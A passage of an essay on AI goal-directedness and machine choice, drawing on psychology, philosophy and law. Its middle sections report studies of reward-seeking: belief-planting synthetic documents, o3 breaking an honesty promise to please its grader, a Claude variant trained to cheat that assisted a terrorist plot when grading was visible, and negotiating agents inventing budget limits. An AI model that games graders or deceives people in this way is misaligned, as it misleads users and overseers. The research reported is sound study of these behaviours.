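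Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper objection is that a goal can be described at many levels of detail, and the same behaviour can fit all of them. A mouse running through a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want the cheese now or be content to claim it for later. Examining a system's internals doesn't avoid the problem, because a researcher who trains a probe to detect goals must first decide which examples count as having one. Goals are even harder to identify when other agents are present. If a mouse walks away from the cheese while a rival is watching, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal description fits a system, and is not an objective measurement of the system itself.

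The maze study is open to this objection. GPT-OSS-20B might have had the goal of reaching the square, following its instructions, or completing the game as players usually do, and its behaviour in an ordinary maze doesn't show which. The useless key distinguishes the first goal from the third, because fetching it doesn't help to reach the square but does fit the way people usually play. Experimenters can distinguish any two descriptions that predict different behaviour in a situation they can arrange, as they did in the devaluation experiments by replacing snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that some finer description will always remain untested. That is a reason to say which goals a test has compared, but it doesn't make every description equally good.

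### Changing what the model believes its grader rewards

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, using an automatic grader's scores as the rewards. Højmark and colleagues set out to compare two descriptions of what such a model learns. It might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two policies look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

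The researchers' solution was to change the model's beliefs so that the two came apart:

1. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which, for example, the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, and users prefer another. The two ways work equally well.
2. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. The documents covered what the grader or the users preferred, but not how AI models behaved.
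3. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used the first way of writing a loop.

Telling the model about the grader in its instructions would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe such a statement, or might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

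Each world includes an opposing preference so that a model can't follow one authority because it expects another to agree. In early trials, the documents described only one authority. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a certain style, reasoned that the leadership would respect the law, and adopted the style. The researchers checked the final method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

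They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking its promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
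| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference, so the late version sided with the grader both times. For the programming-style tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured differences in log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move:

log-odds = ln(*rate* ÷ (1 − *rate*))

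On this scale, the difference in the promise task is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.75 for the early one. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preference among the other authorities changed comparatively little. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

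This is close to how psychologists test rats and people. No grader rewarded the model for acting on the documents, just as a rat gets no pellets in the last step of a devaluation test, so the change in behaviour had to come from what the model had learned about the link between actions and rewards. The test resembles contingency degradation more than devaluation, because the documents changed which action would bring a high score, not the value of a high score. Either way, the late version's behaviour was goal-directed in the strict sense, at least on this task, because the rate of breaking promises to finish work would not have dropped from 87 to 9 per cent if it had been a stored routine.

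The later version of o3 responded much more strongly to the documents about graders than the earlier one did. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that these documents were more persuasive than the others, but both versions read the same documents, so this alone wouldn't explain the gap between them. The later version doesn't seem to have been more impressionable in general either, since its leanings between users, leadership and European law hardly changed. It is harder to tell what the goal was, because a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two. Rajcic and Søgaard's point about fineness of description still applies here.

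The effect may also be limited to some models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One student project is weak evidence compared with the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

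Even in one model, the goal may operate only in certain settings. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks. But like an ordinary Claude model, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. This looks rather like Bargh's idea that an exam hall could activate a student's goal of doing well. The evidence is better in one way, because the researchers could add or remove the cue without changing anything else about the model.

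### Why reward-seeking might spread

Graders score answers and usually can't see the goal behind them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to explain precisely why some traits still become more common during training. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

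A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. A simplified version shows the main idea. Suppose that each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward:

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

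Covariance measures how much two things vary together. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 per cent of its answers. Those answers get an average reward of 0.8 and the rest get 0.5, so the overall average is 0.53. The covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.027, and the trait's frequency rises by 0.027 ÷ 0.53, or about 5 percentage points. The trait spreads because it occurs alongside high scores, even though the grader never rewarded thinking about graders.

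A trait can go along with good scores without contributing to them, and the equation treats both cases alike. So the spread of reward-seeking can't by itself show that reward-seeking was useful. There is reason to expect it to be useful, though, because working out what the grader rewards can help on all tasks, whereas a trick for one kind of task earns rewards only on that kind. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training tasks are diverse enough. Because the strategy works on so many tasks, Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely on it more as developers continue to train them this way.

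Variety should matter for people in a similar way. If the commuter had to reach a different office every morning, no single turn would become habitual, but she would get a lot of practice at finding the quickest route.

### Telling a model that it may choose

In the maze and the promise task, researchers inferred a goal from what the model did. Lehr and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of selfhood*, looked instead for an after-effect of choosing. People who write an essay for a view they don't hold tend to move towards it afterwards, especially if they felt free to refuse. Psychologists have used cognitive dissonance to explain both this effect and the results of Brehm's experiment, in which people chose between products.

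Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its opinion of him. In two preregistered studies, its stated opinion moved toward the essay's position. The shift was much larger when the researchers gave the model the impression that it could choose which essay to write. The researchers suggested that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they did not claim to know the mechanism.

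Cummins and colleagues objected that the text in the model's context is enough to explain the result. A language model produces each new piece of text from everything earlier in the conversation, including the essay it has just written. After several paragraphs of praise for Putin, a favourable opinion is the more natural continuation, and the model can produce one without any discomfort about its own inconsistency. Unlike a person, GPT-4o does not have to remember its essay, because the whole text is still in its context. Deleting the conversation leaves no trace of the essay in the model, whereas the commuter's forgotten decision left her with a habit.

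The strongest evidence for Lehr and colleagues' view is that GPT-4o's opinions moved further when it had apparently chosen which essay to write. The essay was in the context in both cases, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. But the words offering a choice were in the context too. GPT-4o learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people tend to stand by what they have freely said, and it could reproduce that pattern without having chosen anything. It might also write a more committed essay when told that the choice is its own. Researchers could investigate by keeping the wording and the essay the same but attributing both the choice and the essay to somebody else. If the opinions moved just as far, there would be no reason to explain the effect by saying that the model has a self.

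Even a difference there would show only that the model's answers depend on whether the text describes the choice as the model's own. People respond to such descriptions too, like the participants who came to prefer holiday destinations they mistakenly believed they had picked.

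## Arguments over whether artificial systems choose

Whether GPT-4o can choose isn't settled by telling it that it has a choice. Philosophers have argued both for and against choice in artificial systems, though they usually put the question in terms of free will or agency. Some ask what best explains a system's behaviour, while others look at how the system works or where its goals come from. All of these arguments can be tested against the commuter on an ordinary morning, because one that rules out choice in machines might also rule it out in her.

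### List's conditions for free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List defines free will as the capacity to choose and control one's own actions. His argument that machines could have it runs roughly like this:

1. A system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions.
2. A system meets these conditions if nobody can adequately explain its behaviour without assuming that it does.
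3. Some AI systems are, or could become, too complex to explain in any other way.
4. So AI systems can have free will.

An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. For List, a belief need only represent how things are, and a desire need only represent how they should be. A language model could have beliefs in this sense, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict text.

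List thinks this kind of explanation assumes that the agent had alternatives. An economist who explains why a shopper bought tea assumes that the shopper could have bought coffee instead, and chose tea by comparing the two. The comparison may be slow and deliberate or fast and "instinctive".

An agent has causal control if its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. The commuter's intention to get to work makes the difference if she wouldn't have turned towards the bridge without it and, as long as she had it, would still have turned in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of her brain cells doesn't make the difference, because she would have turned even if a few of them had fired differently.

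List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description, so a computer may have alternatives even if its exact state allows only one next state. The description "a model that has promised to be honest but can't finish its work honestly" fits a huge number of exact states. Some of them may lead to a lie and others to an honest answer, so the description leaves both open. But a rough description of the weather also leaves several outcomes open, and nobody thinks the weather chooses, so open possibilities matter only if the system is already an agent.

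List's second premise is meant to exclude simple machines. A mechanical explanation of a thermostat works just as well as saying that it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating. He says the same of a chess computer, since a fixed rule leads from each position to its next move. But if the test depends on which explanations people have, a program could lose its free will when researchers worked out its mechanism, even though the program hadn't changed. List might mean that even someone who fully understood the mechanism would need to treat the system as choosing. That would be much harder to show for any existing model.

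In a later version of the paper, List (2025) asks only whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as a choosing agent. This test seems easier to pass. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that people can sometimes understand a chess program better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. If that is a good explanatory reason, the chess computer may meet at least the first of List's conditions after all.

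List allows that habitual acts can be choices. He always orders drinks without alcohol, and his friends can predict it, but he says the choice is still his. The commuter is just as predictable, but if the sight of the junction triggers her turn whatever the two roads are worth to her, an observer can explain the turn as mechanically as a thermostat's behaviour. She would still have free will, because List defines it as a capacity, and she would use it if she saw a sign saying the bridge was closed. List can therefore show that she is able to choose without showing that she chose the bridge this morning. Similarly, a language model could be capable of choosing even if it didn't choose most of the words it produced.

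### Martela's two agents

In 2025 the Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela argued that some existing systems meet List's conditions. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes his two examples, Voyager and Spitenik. Voyager plays Minecraft by combining a language model with memory, planning and the ability to act in the game. It sets goals, breaks them into plans and adjusts its tactics when they fail. Spitenik is a fictional assassin drone. Martela holds that the only viable way to explain how either one behaves is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will and says it doesn't imply consciousness.

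Martela's drone, Spitenik, can illustrate the argument but can't be evidence for it, since Martela decides what the drone does. Voyager is a better example, but it is a strong claim that goals are the "only viable" explanation of its behaviour. When GPT-OSS-20B made detours for useless keys, a learned association explained the detours better than its goal did. The o3 experiments support Martela more, because what the model had learned about its grader changed its behaviour. List's control condition requires this kind of link between what a system represents and what it does.

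### Keshet's argument from commitment

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(score ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ *T*) over all tokens

The program then usually draws a token at random, using these probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favours high scores. If only "bridge" and "town" are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the program draws "bridge" about 73 per cent of the time when *T* is 1 and about 88 per cent when *T* is 0.5.

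The same question can therefore get different answers, which may look like choosing. Keshet (2026) rightly objects in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that randomness doesn't make an answer the model's own, and *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* makes a similar objection to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of free will. But List doesn't rely on randomness. A model may also still have chosen its answer even if the last step was random, just as someone may still have chosen to drink her coffee despite a random fluctuation in her brain. If a model gives one answer a probability of 99.9 per cent, the interesting question is how it arrived at that number.

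Keshet's main argument doesn't depend on sampling:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be morally responsible.
2. To do this, it needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. Being an agent of this kind is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Systems based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither.
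5. So they lack this kind of free will and are not morally responsible.

"Intentionality" here means being about something, not doing something on purpose. When a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog and means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it.

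Much depends on the fourth premise. Keshet argues that a language model learns only how symbols go together and takes no stance on what it writes. On this view, it may write that people ought to keep promises and later defend breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. The claim that it can't reconcile them looks too strong, since models can often find errors in their earlier answers if someone asks. Keshet would reply that producing a correction isn't the same as regarding the first answer as one's own mistake. This is fair, but it makes it very hard to test whether models lack that capacity.

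Keshet also replies to philosophers who think free will needs only the right sort of responsiveness to reasons. Keshet argues that reasons don't govern a model's behaviour because statistical correlations do. That doesn't follow, since the firing of cells governs the commuter's behaviour and she still responds to reasons. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. It describes models learning to predict human text and says that developers don't use sampling in training, but many models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the models have sampled themselves.

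Keshet requires only the capacity for conscious commitment, not a commitment at the time of acting. The commuter made no such commitment when she crossed the bridge while planning a meeting, but she has the capacity, because she could accept the drive as her own and defend it if someone asked. So could the cyclist who turned towards work by mistake, who was annoyed with herself because she regarded the turn as hers. Keshet's conditions may identify who can answer for their behaviour, but they don't separate the behaviour people choose from behaviour they don't choose.

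### Making oneself and one's own norms

A different argument against machine agency starts from living things. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions for being an autonomous agent, and illustrate them with a bacterium that swims towards sugar:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or maintains itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium makes its own membrane.
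- **Normativity.** What the system needs in order to survive determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings. The bacterium swims, whereas a current merely carries a grain of sand.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the first condition because people maintain it, and the second because its developers picked the measure of error used in its training. It partly meets the third, since an outside prompt starts it, but a model that writes a plan and then follows it is responding to its own text. List doesn't think the need for a prompt matters much. He compares a system waiting for one to a hibernating animal, whose agency is suspended.

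Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as "a mesh of habits" that maintains itself through action, so on this view habits don't threaten agency. Each drive over the bridge strengthens the commuter's habit, but answering a question doesn't change a trained language model. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But he still chooses what to do, and so did the patients with amnesia who picked art prints and then forgot which ones. So a system can apparently choose without forming a memory of its choice.

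A bacterium meets all three conditions, but it would be strange to say that it settles on one option over another, as the commuter did in her first week. Autonomous agency in this sense is therefore not enough for choice. It is harder to say whether choice requires such agency, because everything that people confidently describe as choosing is either alive or, like a company, made up of living things.

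Some of the disagreement is about which kind of agency matters. *The Embodied Hijack* separates five kinds and finds that language models can make things happen and solve problems in pursuit of a goal, but that they lack biological self-maintenance and moral agency and only imitate social agency. *Interrogating artificial agency* recommends looking at both a system's design and its behaviour. This is sensible, because Keshet draws conclusions mainly from the design and Martela mainly from the behaviour.

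### Applying one standard to people and machines

Anyone who claims that the commuter chooses and machines don't needs a standard that separates them. Requiring a conscious commitment at the time excludes machines if they aren't conscious, but it also excludes the commuter. She passes the value test if she would switch roads when the bridge became slower, but the lever-pressing programs pass it too.

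A defender of this looser standard could accept that such programs choose. This sounds odd, but it doesn't mean that the programs feel anything or deserve blame. Someone who finds it too odd could require a conscious decision somewhere in the history of the behaviour. At least some human habits would then count as choices, but the behaviour of such programs probably wouldn't. This requirement also raises the question of whose history counts.

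### Who made the earlier decision?

Suppose a company trains a language model to refuse to diagnose illnesses. The model then refuses without anyone deciding each case, much as a commuter who once chose the bridge keeps taking it without comparing the roads again. But the model's earlier decision was made by the company's staff. That doesn't make each refusal the model's choice, just as parents' decision to train a child to say "thank you" doesn't make each "thank you" the child's choice.

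For Schlosser, a habit that someone picked up from others can become her own if she later consciously endorses it. A model can write that it agrees with its training, but the training may also have produced that agreement, and nobody has established that the model consciously endorses anything. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because other people impose values on the systems and the systems can't critically revise them.

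People don't choose their upbringing either, so the comparison with artificial systems depends on whether a system can revise what it was given. One training method partly allows this. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that developers give a model written principles, have it criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then train it on the rewritten versions. The model's own work shapes its later behaviour, much as practice shapes a musician's playing, but a musician intends to acquire the skill, whereas the model's developers chose both the principles and the exercise.

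Sometimes nobody decided that a system should behave as it does. OpenAI presumably didn't set out to make o3 side with its grader against the company's leadership. The tendency grew because of what training rewarded, much as eating chocolate every night can become a habit without a decision. In other cases, developers decide on the goal but not on how to reach it. AlphaZero's developers decided that it should play chess to win. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes how it learned the game by playing against itself and came up with entirely new moves.

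Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination. That alone doesn't stop the system from choosing. A human taxi driver also gets her destination from the passenger, but she chooses the route.

The remaining possibility is that the system itself made the earlier decision during training, when it produced many answers and rewards strengthened some of them. But this counts as a decision only if those early answers were choices, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The commuter's habit can be traced back to a morning when she consciously compared two roads, but nobody has identified a similar point in the history of a language model.

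### Responsibility without machine guilt

Whether a system chooses and whether its developers are responsible are separate questions. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to negotiate, and the agent lies about the firm's budget. The firm may be responsible for putting the agent in that position even if the agent chose to lie. If the agent chose nothing, the firm is responsible for using a machine that produces lies.

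Keshet holds that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela thinks that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave. He also suggests that responsibility may move from the developer to the agent, although he accepts that free will alone isn't enough for responsibility. List adds that responsibility requires the ability to understand moral matters. Even if a machine had this ability, it would be misleading to say that responsibility moves to it, since employers are liable for much of what their employees do at work even though employees have free will.

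Lawyers already have ways to deal with such cases. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that intent in law is a tool for assigning responsibility and has never been just a report of someone's mental state. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds of their own, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended.

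Under US law on electronic contracts, a program can make a binding contract even if nobody reviews it at the time. The necessary intent comes from the decision to use the program for such deals. Like someone who plans to post a letter when they pass a mailbox, the person using the program decides once and lets something else determine when the act happens.

Gervais and Nay distinguish attribution from status. Attribution means treating conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, while status means being a legal person with rights and duties. They propose that courts consider how independently a system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where people use it. A court could then treat the same conduct as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. Responsibility would still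 fall on people or companies, and the system would gain no right to own property or sue.

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent. In 50 trials, an agent had to set up a working server while files, permissions and settings failed. It often changed its approach and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions. A programming agent, Claude Code, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary scoring with little human steering, so an independent check would be useful. The results show persistence and flexible planning, but not that the agents chose their goals, which the researchers had given them.

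Criminal law is the hardest case, because punishment expresses blame. Gervais and Nay don't think a machine can be a proper target of blame, and would instead ask whether the people who released it consciously ignored a serious risk. This resembles tracing a drunk driver's responsibility back to his decision to drink. In both cases, it can be difficult to show that the person could have foreseen the harm, though evidence that AI agents invent budget limits makes it harder for a firm to claim it couldn't have known.

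### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Dung explains that, on the dominant view, this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates why. If someone blocks its way, it fails to reach its goal, but nothing feels bad to it and nobody seems to have wronged it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly holds that only conscious agency could give a system moral status.

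Other philosophers think some forms of agency could be enough for moral status without consciousness. One reason is that, on some theories, a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants, so things could go well or badly for a system with real desires even if it felt nothing. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists such views as serious possibilities, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a system with no conscious experience could in principle be a person.

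Dung doesn't take a side, but he agrees that merely pursuing goals is not enough, because a system's goals may not matter to it. He suggests that they might matter if the system could reflect on them and endorse or reject them. Someone who thinks consciousness is required will ask why an unfelt endorsement should count for more than an unfelt goal. This objection seems strong, though it partly assumes the view it is meant to defend.

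Requiring consciousness for moral status doesn't rule out future machines. In a 2020 survey, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22 per cent rejected or leaned towards rejecting it.

Moral status also doesn't depend on choosing at every moment. The commuter matters just as much while she crosses the bridge on autopilot as she did when she compared the two roads. A newborn baby matters too, although it has never chosen a route. Formosa and colleagues think moral agency could also exist without moral status. They allow that a future machine without consciousness might be able to act morally, but deny that anyone could wrong it.
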